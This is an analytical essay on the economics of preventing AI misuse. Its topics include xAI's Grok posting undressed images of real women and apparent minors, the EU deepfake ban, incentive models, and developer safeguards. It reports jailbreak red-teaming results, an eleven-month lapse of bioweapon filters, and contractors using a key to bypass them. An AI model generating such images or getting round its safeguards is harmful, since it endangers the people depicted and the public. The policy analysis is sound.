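A delay of a few months can still be valuable. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish, and gave it only to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. In August Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which also has strong cyberattack abilities, so the limited release gave defenders a head start of about four months. Whether that was enough depends on how many of the flaws they fixed in that time and whether users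 had installed the fixes.

### Grok and the undressed photographs

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. A user on X could reply to somebody's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Cases came to light in May 2025, and by late December such requests had become a trend.

Most of the targets were women and girls. In a ten-minute period on 2 January 2026, Reuters counted 102 attempts to put women in bikinis in images. According to one analysis, users made an estimated 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, about 84 times as many as the five largest deepfake websites combined. In a sample of 20,000 Grok images from the turn of the year, about 400 appeared to show people aged 18 or younger. Some users also asked for blood and bruises.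 By early March, Irish police had opened 244 investigations, around half of them into child sexual abuse material.

A woman could become a victim without using Grok, because somebody else only needed a photo of her. She could complain to X or to the police, but she could not change what Grok would do with her picture.

xAI had an unusual degree of control. It had trained the model, it ran the chatbot, and it owned the network on which many of the pictures spread. It could make Grok refuse to undress real people, stop it from posting the results automatically, delete pictures and suspend accounts. At first, though, the company put the responsibility on users. A spokesperson for X said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

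The first restriction came on 9 January, when Grok's account on X stopped making images for users who did not pay and sent them a link to subscribe. Everyone could still alter photos with X's "Edit image" button or on Grok's own website and app. By that date, French ministers had reported the images to prosecutors, the British media regulator Ofcom had contacted X, and the Japanese government had summoned X's local subsidiary. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, raised the possibility of banning X the same day.

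More serious pressure followed within days. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and the British government said it would bring into force a law against making such images. On 14 January California's attorney general began investigating xAI. The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) places X's next announcement later that day. X said the Grok account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers.

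The same announcement included a narrower measure, under which X would stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only in places where doing so was illegal. The harm to the woman in the picture is the same in every country, so a restriction that follows local law was at least partly a response to xAI's own legal risk.

The new limits worked badly at first. The Washington Times (2026) reported the next day that people could apparently still undress photos, and TechSpot (2026) carried reports that the restriction was easy to bypass. Grok's separate website and app continued to produce the images. Still, governments won some concessions by blocking access. The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January and lifted the block on 21 January, after xAI promised to remove certain tools. Malaysia restored access two days later, when X said it had added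 safeguards.

By 19 March xAI had limited image generation on the website and app to paying subscribers as well. In the weeks before, French investigators had searched X's offices in Paris, the British and Irish data protection authorities had opened investigations, and three teenagers from Tennessee had sued xAI over sexual images made from their photos. We can't tell from the timing which of these, if any, influenced the decision, and charging for a popular feature is also an ordinary business decision. People were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes in June.

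It is unclear how much of this episode counts as misuse. X forbade illegal content, so pictures of children clearly broke its rules. But until January, xAI let Grok put adult women in bikinis whenever users asked, so it is hard to argue that those users were acting against the developer's intent.

The sequence of events is good evidence that xAI could have acted sooner, since it made changes within days of governments intervening. It is weaker evidence of why xAI acted. Requests had surged only in late December, and a company may need a couple of weeks to respond to a surge even when nobody is threatening it. Bad publicity, investigations and blocks also arrived almost together, so their effects are hard to separate. Still, the first change left open most of the ways to make such images, and the broader one came after two countries had blocked Grok.

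### The European ban

In May 2026, EU lawmakers and member states agreed to ban AI systems that generate sexualised deepfakes. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) traces the decision to the outrage over Grok. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) treats the "provider", the company that supplies an AI system, differently from the "deployer", which EU law defines as anyone who uses a system for anything other than purely personal purposes. The table uses "deployer" in a different sense. Under the regulation, a deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the forbidden material. A man who uses AI at home to make a fake nude from a classmate's photo is not a deployer under this definition, so mainly the criminal law applies to him.

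A provider breaks the ban if it supplies a system intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. It also breaks the ban if it supplies a general system that foreseeably and repeatably produces such images without significant technical modification and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The provider must take foreseeable misuse into account and correct misuse that it observes or that others report, so it cannot comply merely by forbidding the images in its terms of service.

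The provider's duty depends on how much control it has over the system. The regulation's introductory text suggests that a company running a system through a website or platform could track and report misuse. When people get around the safeguards, the corrections a provider must make depend on how it released the system, including whether it was open source. This is sensible, since a developer can't add a filter to a copy on someone else's computer. But it could weaken the developer's incentive to think about misuse before publishing the weights, when it still has full control. People can remove an open-weight model's refusals by retraining it, so regulators will have to decide how much retraining counts as "significant technical modification".

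The ban would not have covered much of what happened on X. It applies to realistic pictures that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It excludes partly nude pictures in which the intimate parts are covered, so it does not apply to an ordinary bikini picture, even if the woman shown finds the picture humiliating.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that the limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower figure for small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €1 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €70 million, while a small app maker with a turnover of €1 million risks up to €70,000. The threat of a fine is much greater for a company like xAI than for small firms whose whole business is undressing people in images, although an order to shut down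 could hurt a small firm more than the fine.

A fine gives the provider a reason to take care but, unlike the British refund rule, it does not compensate the victim. She can complain to the authorities or go to court herself, and the ban does not change her existing rights under national law.

Enforcement has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular nudification websites still accessible the day after the ban took effect, though one day is too short a test. A more telling sign is that the European Commission, the EU's executive, turned first to the services through which people find the apps. Its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announces requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. These services need not have made the apps, but they are easier to reach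 than an anonymous website owner.

### How AI misuse differs from bank fraud

In the cash-machine cases, the thief took money from the bank's customer, but a person who misuses an AI model may himself be a customer who pays the developer a monthly fee. A strict safeguard may drive him, and some honest users, to a competitor. The restrictions of 9 January made this unusually visible, because a person who wanted Grok to alter a photo on X was invited to subscribe. A reasonable defence of the policy is that payment makes a user easier to identify, but the policy also meant that xAI could earn money from the people it needed to restrain.

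Nobody at the bank's head office wanted the cash machines to pay thieves, and fixing the faults took nothing away from honest customers. But an AI model can do harm while working as its developer built it. A model that can find security flaws is useful both to attackers and to people who want to fix those flaws, so a developer that blocks all such requests makes its product worse for defenders. This gives developers a real reason for weaker safeguards, but also a convenient excuse, and outsiders will often struggle to tell which one explains a developer's choice.

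The bank's victim was a customer with a statement and a contract, so she could at least complain or move her money elsewhere. A woman shown in a picture made by Grok may never have used Grok, and a man who loses his savings to a cloned voice cannot tell which company's software produced it. Neither can punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere, so competition for customers does little to protect them, even where users can judge the product's quality well.

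In this respect AI misuse resembles Varian's example of the careless computer owner, whose machine harmed a stranger. But that owner usually did not know about the attack and gained nothing from it, whereas the developer of a hosted model can see the requests and often gets paid for them. Such a developer is more like Varian's network operators, who could put pressure on their customers. A developer that has published its weights cannot pressure the people who run them in this way.

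## How much will a party spend if it bears only part of the loss?

Even when victims bear most of the loss from misuse, the developer usually bears some of it, since a fine, a lawsuit or a scandal can cost it money. This gives the developer a reason to spend something on safeguards, but less than it would spend if it bore the whole loss. Economists have modeled the likely size of this shortfall, and under some assumptions it is surprisingly small.

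### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002) sets out the standard model of how much a firm should spend to protect information such as a customer list. The firm starts from its expected loss, which is the chance of an attack, times the chance that the attack succeeds, times the money the firm would then lose. If an attack is 50% likely, has a 40% chance of succeeding and would cost the firm $2m if it did, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × $2m = $400,000.

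Spending on security lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. The firm chooses the amount that makes this as large as possible:

expected loss before spending − expected loss after spending − amount spent

Gordon and Loeb assumed that the first dollars spent on security buy a lot of protection, that later dollars buy less, and that no amount of money makes a vulnerable system perfectly safe. The firm should therefore stop spending when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss, and accept the remaining risk.

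Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that the firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss. If each extra dollar removes the same fraction, k, of the remaining expected loss, spending z dollars reduces an expected loss of X to X·e^(−kz), where e is about 2.718. The last worthwhile dollar saves exactly one dollar, so kX·e^(−kz) = 1, and the firm spends ln(kX)/k. As a share of the expected loss, that is ln(kX)/(kX), which is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. They proved the same limit for a second family of curves, in which protection improves more slowly.

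The best amount is often well below the limit. For the simplest curve in that second family, a firm should spend at most 25% of its expected loss. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, a firm with an expected loss of $400,000 should spend $100,000. If the expected loss were half as large, the same formula gives only about $41,000. So a firm that spends a small fraction of what it stands to lose isn't necessarily careless.

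But the 37% limit depends on Gordon and Loeb's assumption that a firm can buy security in small pieces, with no fixed cost for each new measure. If the only way to remove an expected loss of $1m is to buy a machine for $900,000, the firm should buy the machine.

They also found that it does not always make sense to spend the most on the most vulnerable systems. On one of their curves, with $400,000 at stake, extra security was worth buying only if an attack's chance of success was between about 10% and 70%. Below that range the system was already safe enough, and above it a real improvement cost too much. A developer that thinks attackers will always get past its filters has a similar reason to spend little on filters, even if it would have to pay for all the harm.

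The 2002 model counts only the firm's own losses. In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, added the losses a breach causes other people. The same limit then applies to the combined loss. If a firm expects to lose $10m and other people expect to lose $90m, the best level of spending for society could be as high as $37m, but the firm has no reason of its own to spend more than $3.7m. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), warned that rational private firms may underinvest in this way.

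### A developer that bears part of the loss

An invented example shows how spending changes with exposure. Suppose a developer that spends z million dollars on safeguards leaves an expected loss from misuse, in millions, of

100/(z + 1)

With no safeguards the expected loss is $100m, and the first $1m of spending cuts it to $50m. If the developer bears a share s of the loss, it chooses z to minimise its own total cost:

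z + s × 100/(z + 1)

Another dollar is worth spending as long as it saves the developer more than a dollar, which is true while 100s/(z + 1)² is greater than 1. The developer therefore spends 10√s − 1, or nothing if that number is negative.

| Share of the loss the developer bears | It spends | Expected loss that remains | Spending plus loss | Spending as a share of the developer's own initial expected loss |
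|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9m | $10m | $19m | 9% |
| 25% | $4m | $20m | $24m | 16% |
| 4% | $1m | $50m | $51m | 25% |
| 1% | $0 | $100m | $100m | 0% |

If the developer bears 1% of the loss, it spends nothing on safeguards. Spending $1m would prevent $50m of harm, but the developer would save only $500,000, so the safeguard looks like a bad investment.

In this example, making the developer bear a quarter of the loss achieves most of the possible saving. Raising its share from 1% to 25% cuts the total cost by $76m, while raising it from 25% to 100% saves only another $5m. The first safeguards are cheap and effective, so a developer with modest exposure already has a reason to buy them. Partial exposure is less reliable when protection can't be bought in small steps. If the only useful safeguard were a $10m monitoring system that cut the expected loss from $100m to $10m, only a developer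 bearing more than about 11% of the loss would buy it.

The last column shows why comparing a developer's security budget with its own expected loss can be misleading. The developer with a 4% share spends more on security relative to its own expected loss than the fully exposed developer does, yet it leaves five times as much harm.

A developer's expected share of the loss also depends on how often anyone traces the harm to it. If the law made a developer pay for the whole loss, but victims could identify it in only one case in 25, its expected share would be 4%. The share can therefore be low even under a strict law when the harm is hard to trace, as with fraud that uses a cloned voice.

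Lost sales have a similar effect. Suppose every dollar spent on safeguards also costs the developer three dollars in revenue, because some users leave for a less restrictive competitor. Each dollar of protection then costs the developer four. A developer that bears the whole loss would spend $4m, the same as one that bears a quarter of the loss and keeps all its users. Some of the lost revenue would have come from honest users, and inconveniencing them harms society as well as the developer. Losing revenue from people who meant to cause harm hurts only the developer.

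### Using more as well as spending less

A firm chooses how widely to use a risky system as well as how much to spend on protecting it. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, extended the Gordon–Loeb model to firms that deploy AI in their own business. Wider deployment makes the firm more productive, but it gives attackers more ways in and more to damage. Choi's main result is that a firm can end up using AI less as the AI becomes more capable, when a break-in would be very costly and the firm gives more capable systems wider access to its data.

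The same model can show what happens when other people bear part of the damage. For one invented set of numbers, a firm that deploys AI to an extent a and spends d on security makes a profit of

5a − a²/2 − 4a²/(a + d) − d

The third term is the expected loss from break-ins. A firm that bears all of it does best with a = 2 and d = 2, which leaves an expected loss of 4. If the firm bears only a quarter, it does best with a = 4 and d = 0. It uses twice as much AI with no extra security, and the expected loss rises to 16, of which other people bear 12. The firm's profit rises from 2 to 8, but once everyone's losses are counted, the deployment goes from a gain of 2 to a loss of 4.

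Choi studied attacks on the firm itself rather than customers' misuse of a model. But a developer makes a comparable choice when it decides how many people may use a dangerous ability. Anthropic limited use of Claude Mythos Preview by giving it only to trusted defenders, regardless of how much it spent on filters. A developer that bears little of the loss from misuse has less reason to restrict access in this way, and measuring its security budget would not reveal this effect.

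### When the victim has to do the protecting

Now suppose the developer bears none of the loss and the victims bear all of it. They can protect themselves, but only with a blunter tool. They might check every urgent phone call from a relative, for instance, because they have no way to change the software that clones voices. Say they need to spend $25 for the protection that the developer could get for $1. The expected loss, again in millions, becomes

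100/(z/25 + 1)

The victims' best choice is to spend $25m, which leaves an expected loss of $50m and a total cost of $75m. When the developer bore the whole loss, the total was $19m. The victims have every reason to take care but lack the developer's control, so they spend almost three times as much as the developer did in that case and still suffer five times the loss.

A developer bearing only 4% of the loss would have reached the same $50m by spending $1m. A law that made the developer bear even this small share would therefore do more good than one that urged victims to be careful. The size of the gap depends on the invented ratio of 25 to 1. If victims could protect themselves as cheaply as the developer could, the total would be the same whichever of them bore the loss.

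### When protection depends on several parties

Developers, deployers, banks and victims may all add some protection, and the result depends on how their efforts combine. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguished three cases: total effort, where everyone's work adds up; weakest link, where the least careful party decides the outcome; and best effort, where only the strongest party matters. Anderson and Moore illustrated these with a medieval city. In a war of attrition, the city's strength is the sum of all its citizens' efforts. In a siege, where each family guards one stretch of wall, the city is only as safe as the stretch guarded by the laziest and most cowardly family. If two champions settle the war in single combat, the outcome depends on the city's best knight.

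Free-riding is a problem even when efforts add up. In Varian's model, the party that gains most from protection relative to its cost provides all of it, and the others provide none. The developer and the victims from the earlier examples behave this way if their protection adds up. When the developer bears 1% of the loss and the victims bear the rest, the victims spend about $24.7m and the developer spends nothing. When the developer bears 4%, it spends $1m and the victims no longer find it worth spending anything. The expected loss is about $50m in both cases, but protection costs about $24m less in the second because the developer can provide it more cheaply.

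When security depends on the weakest link, the party with the least to gain relative to its cost sets the level of security for everyone. Adding parties then makes the system less reliable, whereas adding them under total effort makes it more reliable. Suppose each developer has a 90% chance of getting its safeguards right. The chance that all of them do is 59% with five developers and 35% with ten. Anderson and Moore concluded that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but more competent programmers, because the work of testers adds up, while one careless programmer can introduce a serious flaw.

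If criminals can choose among AI models, protection depends on the developer with the weakest safeguards. Suppose there are five equally capable models, and four of the developers spend $9m each on safeguards while the fifth spends nothing. A criminal who knows this will use the fifth model, which may be an open-weight model that nobody can monitor, and the $36m that the others spent will not stop him. Their spending may still make sense for them, since it keeps the crime, lawsuits and bad publicity away from their own products. But it moves the harm elsewhere without reducing it, much as chip cards moved some fraud from British shops to foreign cash machines.

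The same problem can occur inside one company, as it did when xAI restricted Grok's account on X but left the "Edit image" button open to everyone.

The weakest-link description is too pessimistic for some kinds of misuse. A criminal needs a model that is capable enough for the job, and the least guarded model may not be. Many people also misuse whichever model is most convenient. The users who had Grok undress women in images on X could have gone to a specialist website, but they could use Grok just by posting a reply. For casual misuse, each developer's safeguards prevent some harm even if a rival has none. The weakest-link description fits better when a determined attacker has time to compare models.

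Best effort matters more on the defenders' side. When one team finds a flaw in widely used software and the maker fixes it, everyone who installs the update is safer, however little they did themselves. This shared benefit is a reason to give skilled defenders the most capable models early, but it also encourages each party to wait for someone else to do the work.

Where safety does depend on the developer with the weakest safeguards, raising that developer's safeguards is worth more than improving the best developer's. A legal minimum for safety is an obvious way to do that, but it can go wrong if it applies to the wrong firm.

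### A safety rule that backfires

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied a developer and a deployer that build a product together. The developer first brings the model to some level of safety, and the deployer can then add more. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue in proportions they agreed on before either started work.

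In the simplest version, all the costs and revenue are set to 1. The product's revenue equals its final level of safety. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so the cost rises faster and faster. If the firms split the revenue equally, their payoffs are:

developer's payoff = ½ × final safety − (developer's effort)²

deployer's payoff = ½ × final safety − (deployer's effort)²

Without any rule, each firm adds 0.25 to safety, because any effort beyond that would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final safety is 0.5, and each firm earns 0.1875.

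Now a regulator requires the deployer's finished product to reach 0.49, slightly less than it already achieves. The rule changes what happens if the developer does nothing. Without the rule, the deployer would still have added only 0.25, so the product would have been half as safe and brought in half as much money, and the developer would have earned 0.125 instead of 0.1875. With the rule, the deployer must supply the full 0.49 itself or leave the market, and it stays because it can still earn a tiny profit. The developer therefore cuts its effort from 0.25 to 0 and still collects half the revenue.

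| Rule | Developer's effort | Deployer's effort | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the deployer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A weaker floor can reduce safety by more than the small fall from 0.5 to 0.49. The developer gains from doing nothing whenever half the required safety is worth more than 0.1875, so any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. A floor of 0.38 would lower its safety to 0.38. A floor above 0.5 on the deployer alone raises safety, but the developer does only enough to keep the deployer in business, and the deployer's profit falls to zero.

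The equal split simplifies the arithmetic, but it also affects how much the developer reduces its effort. In their own proof, Laufer and colleagues let the firms bargain for the split that maximizes their combined profit. The developer then gets about 88% of the revenue and lowers its effort only from 0.25 to 0.245, but safety still ends at 0.49. They also proved that, with costs of this form, whenever a fixed split gives both firms a share, some weak floor on the deployer alone will backfire. Backfiring also occurred in some of the tens of thousands of computed games that included a second quality, performance.

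A floor for each firm works much better in this game. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the deployer must reach 1, each adds 0.5 and earns 0.25, a third more than without any rule. The firms could earn this without a regulator if they trusted each other, but each pays the full cost of its own effort and receives only half of the resulting revenue, so each is tempted to stop early. This is the problem of partial exposure again, except that each firm receives part of the benefit instead of bearing part of the loss. The two floors commit both firms to the higher effort, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

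The game shows how a rule for one firm can replace another firm's voluntary effort, though it is simple and a regulator can't measure "safety" on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a law required only deployers to filter out fraudulent requests. A developer could then decide that refusing them was no longer its job, even if training the model to refuse them would be far cheaper than filtering.

### What changes when the price comes later

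*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) modelled a similar supply chain and found no backfiring. One developer sells access to several deployers, which compete for customers. Accidents cost the deployers money through lost reputation or penalties. Both the developer and the deployers can make accidents rarer by collecting more data for safety training. The developer does its safety work first, then bargains with each deployer over the fee, and the deployers then add their own safety work.

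Each deployer in this model has a target level and adds to the developer's work until the product reaches it. If the developer does more, the deployers do less, but the total never falls. A legal floor has no effect if it is below the target. If it is above the target, it raises the total without reducing the developer's effort, although a very strict floor could lead deployers to stop using AI.

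Tsoy attributes the difference to the way Laufer and colleagues modelled costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events is probably an important reason. In the game above, the firms fix their shares before they do any safety work, so the developer can cut its effort and still keep its half. In Tsoy's model, they agree on the fee after the developer has finished its work, and a developer that has done less has a worse product to sell.

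Both arrangements exist. Many deployers pay for a model that is already on the market, which is closer to Tsoy's version. But a developer can also weaken a safeguard after a deployer has built a product around the model, when leaving may be expensive. I expect backfiring to be more likely in that case.

The developer may still do too little in Tsoy's model. Its safety work helps every deployer, but the developer recovers only part of the benefit through fees. Suppose it captures half of the benefit, and its data suit each deployer's product so imperfectly that quadrupling the data only doubles their value. Under a flat subscription fee, and as long as the deployers still do some safety work themselves, the developer does about a quarter of the work that would maximise the industry's profits. The deployers would gladly pay it to do more, but each bargains separately, and none wants to pay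 for work that helps its rivals.

Competition, however, pushes deployers to spend more on safety. A deployer with a safer product gains partly by taking business from other deployers, so it may spend more than would be best for the deployers' combined profits.

Tsoy also considered what happens if the developer becomes liable for accidents. If the law simply moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the developer, the developer raises its fees enough to cover the cost. Neither side changes its safety work, and their profits stay the same.

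Making the firms liable for losses that neither used to pay gives them a reason to prevent more accidents, because each one now costs them more. It also makes the business less profitable, so they have less to gain from improving it. The firms do more safety work if that work can prevent most of the new cost, and may do less if it can't.

Anderson's argument needs an important qualification when a developer and a deployer can bargain freely, because they can adjust their price to undo a law that moves a loss from one to the other. This depends on the deployer knowing how safe the model is, since otherwise it cannot tell whether a safer model is worth a higher fee. Akerlof's used-car buyers had that problem, and a company that rents a model may have it too. But a third party has no contract with either firm and so no price to adjust. A rule that makes the firms pay for her loss adds a new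 cost to their business, while a rule that only redivides their existing costs may do nothing for her.

### Harm to people who buy nothing

Both supply-chain models assume that firms have a market incentive to make their products safer. Laufer and colleagues assume that customers pay more for a safer product, and Tsoy assumes that accidents cost the deployer money. These assumptions are reasonable in Tsoy's example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice. They fit misuse less well, because someone can make a fake nude of a stranger without either firm losing a sale.

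If safety brought in no revenue in the game of Laufer and colleagues, no firm would make any voluntary effort, so a weak floor would have none to replace and could not backfire. But a floor on the deployer alone would still give the developer no reason to help, unless the deployer would otherwise give up the product. For this kind of harm, the main danger of a weak rule is that it achieves too little, and the case for placing some of the duty on the developer still holds.

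Tsoy's extended model includes harm that the firms don't pay for. Counting this harm changes how much safety work would be best for society, but it doesn't change what the firms choose. The best amount can go down as well as up. Safety work makes AI cheaper to use, so firms use more of it, and this can increase the kinds of harm that safety work doesn't prevent.

Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful. That is rarely true when a developer is trying to prevent cyberattacks, because defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers.

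Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for them either. Gordon and Loeb assumed that a firm cares only about its expected loss, which is sensible for a stolen customer list but not for a disaster that could destroy the firm. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of a biological attack, so a developer cannot calculate the expected loss that the model starts from. Even if it could, its own share of the loss would be small, since a company cannot lose more than it owns.

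## What do AI developers spend on preventing misuse, and why?

Some AI developers spend a good deal on preventing misuse. Anthropic, for example, runs filters on Claude, monitors accounts, pays outsiders to look for weaknesses and withholds some abilities from most customers. On the simplest reading of Anderson's argument, a developer that bears only a small share of the loss from misuse should spend almost nothing to prevent it. Either these companies stand to lose more than a small share, or they care about something besides their own losses.

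No leading developer appears to publish its total spending on preventing misuse or the number of staff who work on it. The available figures are scattered, and most come from Anthropic, which is unusually forthcoming, so they are a better guide to that company than to the industry.

### What the safeguards cost

The best figures are for filters, which are separate AI models that check what a user asks and what Claude writes back, and stop the exchange if it strays into areas such as chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper Anthropic researchers published in January 2025, reports a test of these filters on 10,000 machine-written attempts to get past Claude's safeguards. The share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, but running the model took 23.7% more computing. A week later, the head of the safeguards team at what is now the UK's AI Security Institute said in a talk, *Safeguards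 in 2025+* (Davies, 2025), that nobody had deployed these filters yet and that cost might be the reason.

Anthropic began using such filters that May. By January 2026 its researchers had a design that needed only about 1% more computing. It runs a first check on every exchange, using very little computing, and sends only the suspicious ones to a filter that uses more.

That fall in price matters for Anderson's argument. Suppose a developer spends $1bn a year running its models, and the filter would prevent $100m of expected harm. At 23.7% of that spending, the filter costs $237m and isn't worth buying even for a developer that bears the whole loss. At 1%, it costs $10m and is worth buying for a developer that bears more than a tenth of the loss. Cheaper filters may be enough to explain some of today's spending, although the research that made them cheaper also cost money, and Anthropic has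 not said how much.

Bug bounties, prizes for outsiders who find a weakness, cost much less. Anthropic (2026) lists a bounty programme for flaws in its filters but does not give the amounts. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI advertised top prizes of $25,000 for a general method of defeating their biological safeguards. A developer pays only when somebody succeeds, so a bounty is a cheap way to get many skilled people to try.

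Account monitoring probably costs more, because it takes staff as well as software, but the published numbers measure its results rather than its cost. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous half-year (Anthropic, 2026). We can't infer that misuse or effort grew eightfold, because the total depends on how many people use Claude and can include people banned for using it in countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

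In the same six months, the company sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material. About 84% came from comparing uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known images, a mechanical check that many Internet companies use. Another 2,018 came from software that recognises new images, which is harder to build. This fits the assumption that the first safeguards are the cheapest and most productive, though the number of reports doesn't measure how much either method missed.

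Lost sales are the hardest cost to measure. Anthropic gave up some revenue when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, and its newer public models refuse many biology questions that paying scientists might ask. It has published no estimate of either loss. The clearest example of lost business came from a dispute over what a customer could use the technology for, rather than from blocking criminals. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to permit all lawful government uses, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic later told investors that the dispute could make other customers delay or abandon purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

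### How much developers differ

The UK's AI Security Institute tests safeguards by having experts try to defeat them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said it had got past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the effort required varied enormously. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find a general way around the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The institute attributed much of the variation between models to how much effort companies put into their defences and which kinds of request they chose to guard against.

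Safeguards that take seven hours to defeat will not stop a determined expert. But most people are not experts, and a developer that monitors accounts has a better chance of catching someone who spends a day probing its filters than someone who needs ten minutes. More importantly for incentives, developers' effort makes safeguards harder to defeat. If every model had been equally easy to defeat whatever its developer did, it would have been sensible for developers to spend little.

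Some voice-cloning services lack even safeguards that take little effort. In March 2025 the American consumer group Consumer Reports tested six services that can copy a voice from a short recording. Four of them (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) had no technical way of checking that the speaker had agreed. Users only had to tick a box saying they had the right to clone the voice. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, had added steps that made it harder to clone people without their knowledge. Descript required a recording of the speaker reading out a statement of consent. But four of the six services, including Descript, required only a name and an email address to open an account.

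Requiring a recorded statement costs little compared with filtering every message, so expense is a poor explanation for leaving it out. The requirement does add a step for honest customers and rule out some legitimate projects, such as restoring the voice of someone who has died. But the main difference from biological weapons seems to be that voice fraud is hard to trace to a particular service. One test of six companies is too small to prove this, and some of them may have improved since.

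The gap between large developers is also wide. xAI's slow response to Grok's undressing of people in photographs and the weak refusals of Z.ai's open-weight models suggest much lighter safeguards than Anthropic's. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry closely, recalls Elon Musk saying that xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. Mowshowitz thought this a crazy way to run a company, but it doesn't show how much xAI spent on safety, since a firm could spread that work across teams.

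Reported misuse can differ even among one developer's models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse it found between December 2025 and August 2026. Almost none of the cases involved the company's newer and more capable Fable and Mythos models, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). The exception was a covert campaign to copy a model's abilities. Stronger safeguards on the newer models may explain this, but those models had also been available for less time, and Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so the pattern only suggests that the safeguards helped.

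### Eleven months without a filter

Spending on a filter does not prevent misuse while the filter is off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure in August 2026 that its filters for biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic acknowledged that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker it plans for.

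The cause was a setting meant only for internal work. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic never reached reviewers.

After finding the gap, Anthropic used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to review everything people had typed on those platforms during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing, leaving 62. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen testing conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either peaceful or harmful research.

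This is fairly good evidence that no contractor openly used Claude to plan a weapon. It is weaker evidence about a careful contractor, because staff read only a small part of what the model flagged and would have missed anything the model failed to recognise. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concluded that it probably had other gaps it didn't know about, and raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

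In April, an outside tip revealed a separate failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models for things other than their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic ended the access on the day it found out.

For eleven months, customers and regulators who trusted the filters had no obvious way to tell that a large group of people could avoid them. They learned this from Anthropic. The company may have disclosed it out of conviction, but it was also preparing to sell shares, and a firm that hides a known failure from investors risks a lawsuit when they find out.

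### What misuse could cost a developer

The preparations ended in October 2026 with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus American companies must file before selling shares to the public. Its section on risks runs to 69,800 words. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the same section of Meta's prospectus at 15,600. Companies write these sections partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so the length doesn't reliably show how worried they are. Anthropic's prospectus is useful here because it lists the ways harm to other people can become a loss for the developer.

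Anthropic told investors that it expected regulation and damage to its reputation to hurt it if criminals caused harm with its models or if its safeguards failed to stop them. Nolan quotes its examples of malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, and its warning that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. The company added that its public statements about the dangers of AI might help people who sue it.

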